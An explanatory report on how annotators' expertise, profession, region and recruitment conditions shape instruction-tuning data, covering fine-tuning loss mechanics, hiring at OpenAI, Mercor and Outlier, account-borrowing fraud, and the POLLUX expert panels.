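# How the backgrounds and LLM experience of expert annotators shape instruction-tuning datasets

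## What instruction-tuning data is and how a writer's habits reach the model

An instruction-tuning dataset pairs prompts with good answers. Developers use it to train a language model to follow instructions, and people write part of it by hand. People who write, edit or judge training data are called annotators, or writers when the task is writing. Some annotators are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through an online platform, usually without a check of their subject knowledge. Others are expert annotators, whom a developer or its contractor chooses for a degree, a profession or a tested skill. A doctor and a crowdworker may well answer a medical question differently, and so may two doctors in different countries. Whether such differences reach the finished model depends on the training method and on what happens to the text before training.

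### From base model to assistant

A large language model starts as a base model, trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). By default, it only continues the text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

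Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brings about the change by training the model on instruction-response pairs, each consisting of a prompt a user might type and an answer worth imitating. Software first puts each pair into a fixed layout, the chat template, which marks where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. Training then adjusts the model to reproduce the answers, token by token. In an exercise that accompanies the textbook, a base model with about a billion parameters trains on No Robots, a human-written dataset of roughly ten thousand examples. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it answers concisely and then stops.

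The quantity that training drives down is the loss. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, with *T* tokens in all, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out this derivation for expert solutions to physics problems.

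The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token the writer wrote next. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so these affect training only through the choice of writers and of which answers to keep.

### What the prompts decide

The training loss usually leaves out the prompt's tokens. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) multiply each token's loss by one if it belongs to the answer and by zero if it belongs to the prompt. The model therefore doesn't learn to write prompts or to imitate a prompt writer's spelling or manners, but the prompts still determine which tasks it practises.

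Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same 13-billion-parameter base model on each of twelve datasets. The base model scored 14.5 on a test of school mathematics. It scored 40.0 after training on a collection of step-by-step solutions, but only 18.0 after training on Dolly, a general human-written dataset. A dataset of programming tasks raised the coding score from 28.6 to 34.2. The datasets differ in their answers as well as their prompts, so the differences in score cannot be attributed to the prompts alone.

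Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the answers. They collected about 454,000 opening messages that real users had typed to chatbots, generated new answers with an open model, and compared the result with datasets whose prompts a model had written. In one matched comparison, the same model wrote all the answers and each dataset had 49,052 examples. A small model trained on the human prompts scored 6.20 on a test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, while the same small model trained on the model-written prompts scored 5.61. A second matched comparison used a different model to write the answers and 200,000 examples per dataset. The scores were 6.50 with human prompts and 5.82 with model-written ones.

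This is direct evidence on instruction data that the source of the prompts can change the model even when that source plays no part in writing the answers. However, the comparison is between people and a machine, not between groups of people. It is reasonable to infer from it that a tax accountant's prompts would train a different model from a student's, but the comparison doesn't test this.

### What the answers decide

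An invented example shows how the other route works. Two writers answer the prompt "I burned my hand on a pan. What should I do?" The first, a burns nurse in Manchester who has hardly used a chatbot, writes, "Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes, then cover it with cling film." The second, an office worker in Ohio who uses a chatbot every day, writes, "Sorry to hear that! Here are some steps: 1. Cool the burn for 10 minutes. 2. Cover it with plastic wrap."

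The answers differ in tone from the first word, which is "Hold" in the nurse's and "Sorry" in the office worker's. Suppose the model gives "Hold" a probability of 0.05 and "Sorry" 0.20. The loss on the first word is then 3.0 for the nurse's answer and 1.6 for the office worker's. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) give the gradient for each candidate token as the model's probability minus the target. Standard training sets the target at one for the written token and zero for every other. The nurse's example therefore gives "Hold" a gradient of −0.95, which raises its probability, and "Sorry" a gradient of 0.20, which lowers it. Her answer trains the model away from sympathetic openings even though she had no opinion about them. Xie and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the method, since a prompt often allows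 several correct phrasings and styles.

When the data contains both kinds of answer, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. If seven writers open with "Hold" and three with "Sorry", the combined loss on that token is −7 log *p* − 3 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of "Hold". This loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, so training moves the model's probabilities toward the make-up of the annotator pool, meaning everyone who contributed to the dataset and their shares of the work.

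The remaining differences between the two answers contribute to the same sum. List numbers are tokens too, so the model learns format as readily as wording. It learns British usage from "cling film" and American usage from "plastic wrap". The cooling time, "20" in one answer and "10" in the other, is the only difference that should matter to a patient, but it contributes to the loss in the same way as the choice between "cling film" and "plastic wrap". Because different words precede the number in each answer, the model may also learn to associate the longer time with plain prose and the shorter one with cheerful lists.

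Writers of longer answers can also have more influence on the model. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented model, describes a loss summed over all tokens, which gives each token equal weight. If two writers produce the same number of answers, but one averages 100 tokens an answer and the other 300, the second supplies three quarters of the training signal. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training that begins with an average over all tokens and then switches to counting every conversation equally. After the switch, the two writers would have equal weight.

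Wang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the size of such effects. Two of the datasets they used, Dolly and Open Assistant, consist of pairs that people wrote from scratch, and the Open Assistant answers are more than twice as long on average. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on Dolly beat an older OpenAI model 13.7% of the time, and the one trained on Open Assistant beat it 58.1% of the time. On school mathematics, the Dolly model scored slightly higher, 18.0 to 15.0. GPT-4's verdicts also correlated with the number of different tokens in an answer, so part of the gap in win rates is probably due to a preference for longer answers. The two projects differed in size, prompts and procedure as well as in their writers, so these figures can't isolate an annotator effect (the part of the variation that is due to who did the work).

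Real datasets seldom hold several answers to one prompt. Instead, different writers' answers to similar prompts influence the model in different directions, and a quirk matters only if it recurs. People do write in recurring ways. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) describes a test of whether a model could recognise who had written an example in several language-understanding datasets. For one worker, who had produced 24% of a science-question dataset, the model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications, with a maximum of 1) was 0.8. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the writers of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from the text alone, and it was right for 55%. That works only for people whose writing the model has seen before. When a sister model was tested on 91 stories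 by writers it had rated as unknown to it, it named none of them correctly. Neither experiment involved instruction data, but they establish that text carries its writer's marks, which is a precondition for fine-tuning to pass them on.

Models probably learn some of a writer's traits more easily than others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which instruction-tuned models learned the structure of their examples without becoming more accurate or better at reasoning. If that holds generally, the model may pick up the nurse's plain manner more reliably than her knowledge of burns.

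### Four traits of a writer

The nurse and the office worker differ in four ways. Expertise is knowledge of the subject, which a degree or a test can show. Profession is the work a person does, which has its own conventions about what an answer should contain. A pharmacologist and a pharmacist, for example, may know much the same about a drug but explain it differently. Region includes where a person lives or grew up, their first language, their variety of English, and the laws and institutions that seem normal to them. LLM experience is how much someone has used large language models, or worked on training data for them, before the task.

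These traits tend to vary together. For example, a developer that hires lawyers in one country and crowdworkers in another changes at least three of them at once.

### Kinds of data

Instruction data can be written by people, converted from existing datasets, or generated by a language model, a division that Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) drew up for a Polish dataset in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*. Converted data can still contain human writing. Ziems and colleagues point out that the Natural Instructions dataset took its prompts from guidelines that benchmark developers had written for their crowdworkers. They add that people don't usually write prompt-answer pairs entirely from scratch, because it takes so much labour. Of the twelve earlier datasets that Ma and colleagues list, people wrote both prompts and answers in two, models wrote both in seven, and people wrote the prompts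 and models the answers in three. In those last three, human writers have only the first route of influence.

Much of the research on annotators concerns other kinds of data altogether.

| Kind of data | What the annotator supplies | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | A prompt, an answer, or both | The model learns to reproduce the answer |
| Preference data | A choice of the better of several answers | A separate training step favours answers like the chosen one |
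| Rubric | A list of criteria for a good answer | A person or a model scores answers against it |
| Benchmark | Test questions, usually with correct answers | Measuring what a model can do |
| Classification labels | A category for an existing text, such as "toxic" | Training or testing a classifier |

Preference data is the easiest to confuse with instruction data, because both shape the same assistant. The usual method is to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, with the loss −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). The function σ is increasing and maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The annotator judges text that a model typically wrote, so the data reflects her taste but not her own spelling, phrasing or factual errors.

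A study that finds regional differences in ratings or labels therefore shows that background affects judgment, but not whether it affects what people write. Benchmarks with human-written questions are closer to instruction data because their contributors also produce text.

### Between the writer and the training run

Guidelines influence what annotators write. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values an annotation project prioritizes. Writers can also copy patterns from their instructions, as crowdworkers did in the benchmarks that *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examines. A habit that a group of writers seems to share may therefore come from whoever wrote their guidelines. On those benchmarks, models scored 56.4 on average on test examples that followed such a pattern and 52.4 on the rest. For larger models the gap shrank to 54.8 against 53.4,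 and on some of the datasets it reversed.

Editing and filtering come next. A reviewer who corrects every answer to a house style removes some of the writer's tone and adds some of her own. Automatic steps can go further. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports using GPT-4.1 to rewrite samples from an older instruction dataset for clarity. The team then discarded samples on which a smaller model's attempts agreed too little or too well with the reference answer. Role-play fans were heavily represented in chat logs from real users. One fictional character appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 samples, so the team limited each character to at most ten. These steps prepared data for a later reinforcement-learning stage, but the same operations can be used at other stages.

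Mixing human-written examples with synthetic ones further reduces the human share of the data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, early recipes such as the one for OpenAI's InstructGPT used around ten thousand instruction examples, mostly from people, whereas Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly synthetic. Ten thousand human-written examples added to a million synthetic ones would make up about 1% of the total. According to the same textbook, models can recover from some noise in the instruction data if further training stages follow.

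A writer who contributes a small share of the dataset can still have considerable influence in some areas. The loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns in particular contexts, so a writer's habits should persist more where fewer other examples cover similar ground. A maritime lawyer, for example, might write one example in a thousand and still supply nearly everything the dataset contains on salvage claims.

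## How the writers are recruited and screened

A developer that wants a maritime lawyer to write answers about salvage claims has to find one, assess her skill, explain the task, pay her, and check her work. People drop out or fail at each step, so the annotators who remain are never a random sample of their profession. They may share traits that their job titles don't show, such as a need for money, free evenings, or a habit of agreeing with the developer's staff.

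### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The company found candidates on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI, which supplies data work to AI developers. Recruiting this way favoured people who already did freelance work online.

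OpenAI then screened candidates on four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked several model answers by quality, and OpenAI compared both sets of judgments with its researchers' own. They also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI added this question because it could not legally choose contractors by demographic group but still wanted a team that covered many groups. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for writing, but OpenAI applied them loosely and made the final choice by judgment.

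None of the criteria concerned knowledge of a subject. The process favoured people who shared the researchers' views of what was good or offensive and who could write tactfully. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. Its members agreed with one another's rankings 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened contractors, and the two groups preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate. These results suggest that screening did little to change how contractors judged answers, but they do not show whether untested people would have written the same answers.

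The screened contractors wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning and 11,295 of the training prompts (89%). The other 1,430 prompts came from users of OpenAI's earlier models. The 89% figure overstates how much the contractors composed, because early in the project they wrote general instructions with several worked examples, and the team turned each instruction into several training prompts by sampling different examples. The resulting prompts were long and their answers short. Across the training and validation data, answers averaged 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for users' prompts. User prompts therefore accounted for about 11% of the training examples but about 22% of the answer tokens, so if every token has equal weight, they influenced training more than their share of examples suggests.

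Once hired, the contractors worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Any eagerness to please in the training answers may therefore come from the instructions.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other nationalities had 5%, or one person, each. About three quarters were under 35. The highest qualification was an undergraduate degree for 53%, a master's for 37% and high school for 10.5%, and none had a doctorate. The respondents were well educated, but OpenAI had not chosen them as subject experts. Because the survey was anonymous, its results can't be matched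 to what each person wrote, so they don't show how much of the dataset came from each group.

### Volunteers and employees

The Open Assistant dataset, which did well with GPT-4 as judge in Wang and colleagues' comparison, came from volunteers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, count more than 13,500 of them and 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 95% of them submitted by people. There was no entrance test, so the make-up of the pool depended largely on who heard about the project. English dominates because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine-learning community. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. (Aya, a later volunteer project, set out to recruit speakers of many languages.)

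Screening took place after the writing and favoured people whose work other volunteers liked. These volunteers labelled messages for spam, guideline breaches and quality, and ranked competing answers to the same prompt. The website awarded points, with more for highly ranked answers, and published leaderboards. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" of the contributors who had drawn the most complaints, and could delete everything a person had written.

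The organisers announced a survey of those volunteers on the project's Discord server, a group chat, and received 270 responses, about 2% of the pool. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education and knowledge of AI varied widely, and for about 40% this was their first contribution to an open-source project. Kilcher and colleagues caution that Discord users and active contributors were more likely to respond. That bias could be useful for studying the text, since a small number of very active people wrote a large part of the dataset, but weighting responses by the number of messages each person wrote would have been better.

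In March and April 2023, more than 5,000 employees of Databricks, a data-software company, wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers for Dolly, encouraged by a contest with prizes for the top contributors. Databricks had screened these employees for jobs such as engineering and sales, rather than for writing training data. The writers were therefore people a software company wanted to employ who also had the time or competitive spirit to take part. They averaged about three examples each, so unless the contest led a few people to write much of the dataset, no single employee's habits could have affected it much. Habits common across the company could have had a larger effect.

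### Finding and interviewing experts

By 2025 developers were paying for people with much more specific knowledge. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. He traces the change to the shortcomings of training on people's grades for answers, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were often unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. To get a similar check for finance or advertising, AI companies began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like.

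Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit these professionals and sell their work to developers. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the recruits. Dzieza also found listings for chefs, police sergeants, archivists and experts in the humour of young North American teenagers. Mercor says it has around 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, and Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees. Neither figure shows how many of these people write training examples.

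Many expert annotators don't write instruction data. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade model-generated answers. Others write rubrics. The work closest to instruction data is writing what the trade calls "golden outputs", which are ideal answers to prompts, and "reasoning traces", which explain every step toward those answers in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. These jobs can overlap. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, an ideal answer and then a rubric for it, so one person's idea of a good answer could enter the data through both the answer and the rubric.

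Recruiters look for well-qualified people who have trouble finding work. Dzieza describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who moved into content marketing, lost much of that work to automation, and found Mercor through a LinkedIn post. Scale AI's platform Outlier approached a recent journalism graduate directly, according to Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). Outlier also attracted a man in Brighton who wanted extra income before starting a PhD in literature, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Handshake, a careers network for students, recruited more than 1,000 trainers in six months. Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, links this to cuts in research funding and a stalled market for entry-level jobs.

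Mercor also pays several hundred dollars for a successful referral. One screenwriter joined after a colleague posted a link in a Writers Guild of America Facebook group. Such referrals bring in people who know one another and may have similar training and tastes.

Given how they are recruited, lawyers in such a pool are probably more often between jobs, early in their careers or semi-retired than lawyers in general. The recruitment methods can't show whether their answers differ from those of a busy partner at a law firm.

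Mercor's next step is an interview with an AI system. Katya talked over her webcam to a male voice called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later she received an offer. To accept, she had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Automated interviews give the companies no reason to limit the number of candidates, and Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

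Interviews favour people who talk well about their work and whose answers fit their résumé. OpenAI's 2022 test was narrower but closer to the task, since candidates wrote answers that someone then graded. Some newer projects add their own assessments. A background check can confirm a person's identity or degree, but a medical degree is weak evidence that someone can explain a burn to a frightened parent.

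### Onboarding and pay

Recruitment favors writers who can respond quickly. One of Katya's offers arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after signing. This put people at a disadvantage if they were putting children to bed or wanted to read the contract carefully.

New recruits don't learn whose model they are training. Managers call the developer "the client" and give each project a codename. Workers who find out the client's name aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field to improve models for "a top AI lab". The secrecy also affects what they write, because a doctor who doesn't know whether the assistant is for patients or hospital staff has to guess how much to explain, or follow the guidelines.

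Writers can't always rely on the guidelines. Lawyers, designers and scientists told Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. When one television producer's colleagues asked for guidance, they got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use their judgment. Two specialists on such a project may write differently because they asked different managers, and an outsider could easily mistake this for a difference in expertise.

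Pay varies widely by profession. The highest rate in the table below comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and several others come from job listings collected in Gad Allon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*

| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Physician or physician assistant, for a short research survey | $200 | Allon |
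| Finance expert | $150 | Allon |
| Biology PhD with laboratory experience | $60–80 | Allon |
| Copywriter | from $45 | Dzieza |
| Tagging Instagram videos | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

These are mostly advertised rates, and what people earn depends on how much work they get. A playwright told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month. One of Katya's projects ended within days of her joining it. Her later project paid $8 an hour less than a nearly identical earlier one, and workers had to do more in the same time. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of falling pay and rising demands. Mercor's spokesperson replied that this is contract work, which can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

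Low pay can change which states annotators come from. When Mercor cut the pay for tagging videos from $21 to $16, the new rate fell below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that the company wouldn't actively hire from those states but that people already on the project could stay. Regional English may hardly matter for this task, which produced classification labels, but on a writing project the same rule would gradually replace Californians with writers from states with lower minimum wages.

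### Review and removal

Other workers review the finished examples, and software monitors the people who make them. A program called Insightful recorded everything that Chris, the television producer, did on his computer. He could lose pay for time it marked as unproductive. Some colleagues who posted that they had exceeded the target time for a task were gone the next day. Chris began switching the program off while he read instructions, and he worked unpaid when he exceeded the target. A retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, at which point she began using chatbots for help, against the rules.

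These conditions favour fast writers with flexible days and few other options, who may not be the people with the most to teach a model. A specialist who spends two hours checking a dosage could lose her place to someone who relies on memory. The effect on quality is still conjecture, because the reporting covers working conditions and doesn't compare the answers of writers who stayed with those of writers who left.

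Who stays also depends on developers' changing needs. A developer may discover that its model is weak in chemistry, order a batch of data from chemists, pause the project to test the results, and then ask only for organic chemists, so the firm removes everyone else. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter quoted in Longreads, was "hired and fired" on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. On Surge AI's platform, people often learn that they have been dismissed only when they log in and find no tasks.

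Some projects accept only "stumpers", prompts that the current model fails on. A man with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week on such a project. Late in 2025, the model began to find the right papers even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and he struggled to finish even one a week. The requirement favours people who know where models fail as well as people who know linguistics. It also skews the prompts toward odd or difficult cases that ordinary users may seldom raise.

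A pool of writers and its working conditions can change considerably during a project. Someone who joined in the first month may have been well paid and unhurried, while her replacement in the sixth may have worked against a timer for less money. If a dataset records only each writer's degree and country, a change in the text between those months could be mistaken for a difference between the writers when it is partly due to their working conditions.

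### When the stated background is false

Pay that depends on location gives people a reason to lie about where they are. Outlier pays the customary rate in each country, so the same work earns far more through a Canadian account than through a Kenyan one. To open an account, a person supplies a name, address and phone number and uploads identification and tax details. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates the trade in accounts that has developed in response to these checks.

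Account sellers need a real resident of a country where the work pays well. Posing as a man in Spain, the investigators met a dealer with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to register an account in their name. He connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a commercial VPN, whose addresses are widely known. The investigators then received a text message with a verification link on the Spanish phone, and they stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. The dealer said he obtained ten such accounts a day.

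Dealers have an incentive to exaggerate. When the investigators tried to buy an account for $70, the seller took the money, demanded and received another $30, then asked for $50 more and never handed over a password. Some of the market is evidently fraud against would-be workers, who never get an account and so write nothing.

In a second experiment, the investigators used a Romanian alias to advertise for people to work on an Outlier account in exchange for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya replied and said they could get around the location checks. One offered to work in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and showed a Canadian account that he had used the week before. He said its owner let him keep half the earnings. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account, with dates and project names. A third managed a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

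Outlier did not answer directly when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain who performed its tasks. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who works for the platform had noticed many more bans. Other reports suggest that working through someone else's account is common. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real or fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes workers who share tips on WhatsApp about disguising their location and keeping spare accounts in case of suspension. AlgorithmWatch doesn't estimate what share of completed tasks comes from borrowed accounts, and that share can't be calculated from the number of groups or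 blocked accounts.

Borrowed accounts would tend to make regional differences look smaller than they are. Suppose that answers by Canadians average 40 tokens more than answers by Kenyans, and that Kenyans write a quarter of the answers submitted through Canadian accounts. The measured gap is then 0.75 × 40 = 30 tokens. In general, if a share *q* of one group's recorded work comes from the other group, and none of the other group's recorded work comes from the first, the measured difference is (1 − *q*) times the true one. The same calculation applies to differences between people with and without a degree, if some of those without one work through the accounts of those who have one.

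Leaked documents from Scale AI also cast doubt on annotators' expertise. Futurism, citing the magazine Inc., reports on "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI systems that specialists were supposed to staff. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text from GPT models. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes Inc. as asking whether workers without the required credentials had spoiled Google's data. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". The documents are good evidence that an expert label didn't guarantee expert work at the point of submission, but they don't show how much of the bad work reached Google.

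A dataset may list a qualified doctor among its annotators but contain nothing the doctor wrote about medicine. Outlier recruits people with backgrounds in medicine, economics and science, but according to Eastern Eye, several workers said they had to collect and tag material from social media.

### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI's account of InstructGPT gives the size of the pool, the hiring channels, the screening criteria and the results of a small survey. Public information about the newer expert pools comes largely from journalists and former workers. Dzieza names OpenAI and Anthropic as past or present clients of Mercor. AFP reports that Anthropic works with Surge AI, and that Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on their relationships with Scale AI. Outlier doesn't reveal its clients, but AlgorithmWatch cites documents indicating that Google and Meta are among them. Knowing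 a company's clients doesn't establish which writers worked on which model.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic says that workers from data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay. This statement doesn't cover the writing of example answers or give the workers' countries or qualifications.

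Developers could probably find out more about the writers if they wanted to. Tech Policy Press cites an investigation by the research group SOMO, which found that one large technology company accounted for 48% of a data firm's profits. A customer that large can insist on records of who did the work, though the records would be only as reliable as the identity checks behind them.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta report that they collected 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning and that data from different annotation platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance. This is direct evidence that the choice of supplier for instruction data can affect the trained model. However, suppliers differ in their instructions and checks as well as in their people, and the paper doesn't name the vendors or describe their writers.

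## What expertise and profession change in prompts and answers

A lawyer and a crowdworker who write training examples may differ in the tasks they think of, how correct and complete their answers are, and which professional conventions their answers follow. A dataset can reflect one of these differences without the others. For example, if a lawyer writes the prompts and a language model writes the answers, the dataset reflects the lawyer's sense of what clients ask but not her knowledge of the law.

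### Tasks, correctness and conventions

Finance prompts show how professional experience can change the tasks that experts write. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that NVIDIA built with scientists and business professionals. One finance expert wanted help assessing a new investment-bank unit for healthcare, social and environmental projects, and chose as a test case the International Finance Facility for Immunization, which raises money for vaccines on capital markets. The prompt asks how the facility used securitization (turning future payments into bonds that investors can buy), what risks it faces, and which three to five other causes could copy it. A finance prompt from another benchmark asks only about the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. Someone with no experience of investment banking could easily have written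 that prompt, but probably not the one about vaccine bonds.

A reviewer's comment on a Russian appeal ruling drafted by a model covers both correctness and convention. The comment comes from POLLUX, a benchmark of how well models write in Russian, which Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) present in *Eye of Judgement*. On correctness, the reviewer pointed out that the model had overlooked the separate procedure and rules for sports disputes. The reviewer also objected that a ruling in a complex dispute should be several times longer and give the parties' arguments and the court's reasons in detail. This second objection is about convention, since a reader who only wants to know who won might prefer the shorter draft.

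A profession's conventions can also enter the dataset through the prompt. The finance expert asked for an investment memo that was mostly text, walked through the reasoning, and didn't rely on tables and bullets. A model answering this prompt would have to follow that format, so some of the profession's habits would reach the training data even if no professional wrote the answer.

### Ten panels of Russian experts

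The POLLUX team, most of whom work at the Russian bank Sber, grouped Russian prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, into 35 broad types of task. Ten expert panels then divided these into 152 narrower tasks and wrote 2,100 prompts. The panels covered editing, science, literature, journalism, law and business, translation, role-play and entertainment, STEM problems, programming, and general questions. To represent ordinary users, the team added a crowd panel that scored models' answers on qualities such as naturalness and readability.

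The panels' professions influenced the tasks before anyone wrote a prompt. Journalists chose genres based on their work experience rather than theory. Their list included the pamphlet and the feuilleton (a short satirical newspaper piece), both of which they considered nearly extinct. Editors built tasks around mistakes they had often corrected in native speakers' writing. The translation panel tested how well a model restructures sentences, and left out technical terminology because covering it would have required specialists in many fields.

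The panels also defined difficulty differently. The journalists considered a news item easy and an analytical article hard. The legal panel considered a text easy if a non-specialist could write it from stock phrases. POLLUX did not have crowdworkers write prompts for the same tasks. They might well have chosen other genres and defined difficulty in other ways.

The appendix to Martynov and colleagues' paper profiles roughly 45 people who wrote prompts, including a novelist with two published books, a museum curator, and an associate professor at Moscow State University who coaches students for an international school olympiad. Many of the others are editors. The selection criteria were a relevant education, professional experience and familiarity with language models.

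The profiles also show that a panel's name can be a poor guide to its members' professions. Of the four prompt writers listed under law, diplomacy and business, only one gave her profession as lawyer. The others were a copywriter and editor, an editor with a degree in public administration, and an IT specialist with a master's degree in law. Translation and programming each have only one listed prompt writer, so it is impossible to tell whether that writer's habits are typical of the profession.

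Prompt writers could not take texts from the internet or consult printed or digital sources, because the team feared that models might have been trained on such texts and would then answer unrealistically well. An expert who wanted a model to summarize an article therefore had to write the article first. Prompts took about two hours each on average, or two and a half if they exceeded 2,500 characters, and writers earned $10.73 an hour. Two of the paper's authors checked whether each prompt fitted its task and level of difficulty, and returned 16% for revision, a figure that reflects departures from the plan rather than factual errors.

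The ban on sources makes sense for a test but would be a poor rule for people writing training answers. Lawyers look up statutes at work, and doing so improves their answers.

The team later had three language models generate prompts for many of the same tasks. Experts' requests for a literary text averaged 11 words and the models' 117. For advice, the averages were 25 and 85. When the prompt included a text to work on, the experts' prompts were longer. Their summarizing prompts averaged 446 words and the models' 118. Martynov and colleagues describe the generated prompts as formal and similar to exam questions, and the experts' as closer to what real users type.

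Some of this difference probably comes from the instructions. The team told the models to work the requirements into each problem and avoid generic problems, which encourages longer problems, but told the experts to leave out extraneous information. The comparison is also between experts and models, so it doesn't show how experts' prompts differ from other people's.

On some types of task, the experts' prompts were more repetitive than the models'. The team scored how often sequences of six or more words recurred across prompts. The experts scored zero on most types of task, but they scored 33.6 on prompts that asked for new code, compared with 9.2 for the models, and 40.8 on STEM exercises, compared with 7.3. The team had already removed near-duplicates from the generated set, which lowered the models' scores. Still, the experts' repetition is unsurprising, because only one person is listed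 for programming and three for five STEM subjects, and a few busy writers are likely to reuse a template.

### How good the experts' answers were

Panel experts also answered 140 of the prompts, and other experts scored these answers from 0 to 2. The human answers averaged 1.553. The best of the seven models, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 1.542. The 140 answers cover 25 types of task, with five to six answers per type, so a difference of 0.011 means very little. The results for individual tasks vary much more.

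| Task | Experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving activities | 1.701 | 1.182 |
| Translation between English and Russian | 1.743 | 1.433 |
| Literary text | 1.550 | 1.413 |
| Scientific text | 1.571 | 1.508 |
| Official text | 1.445 | 1.502 |
| Summarizing | 1.566 | 1.671 |
| Advice | 1.524 | 1.707 |
| Recommendations | 1.391 | 1.647 |

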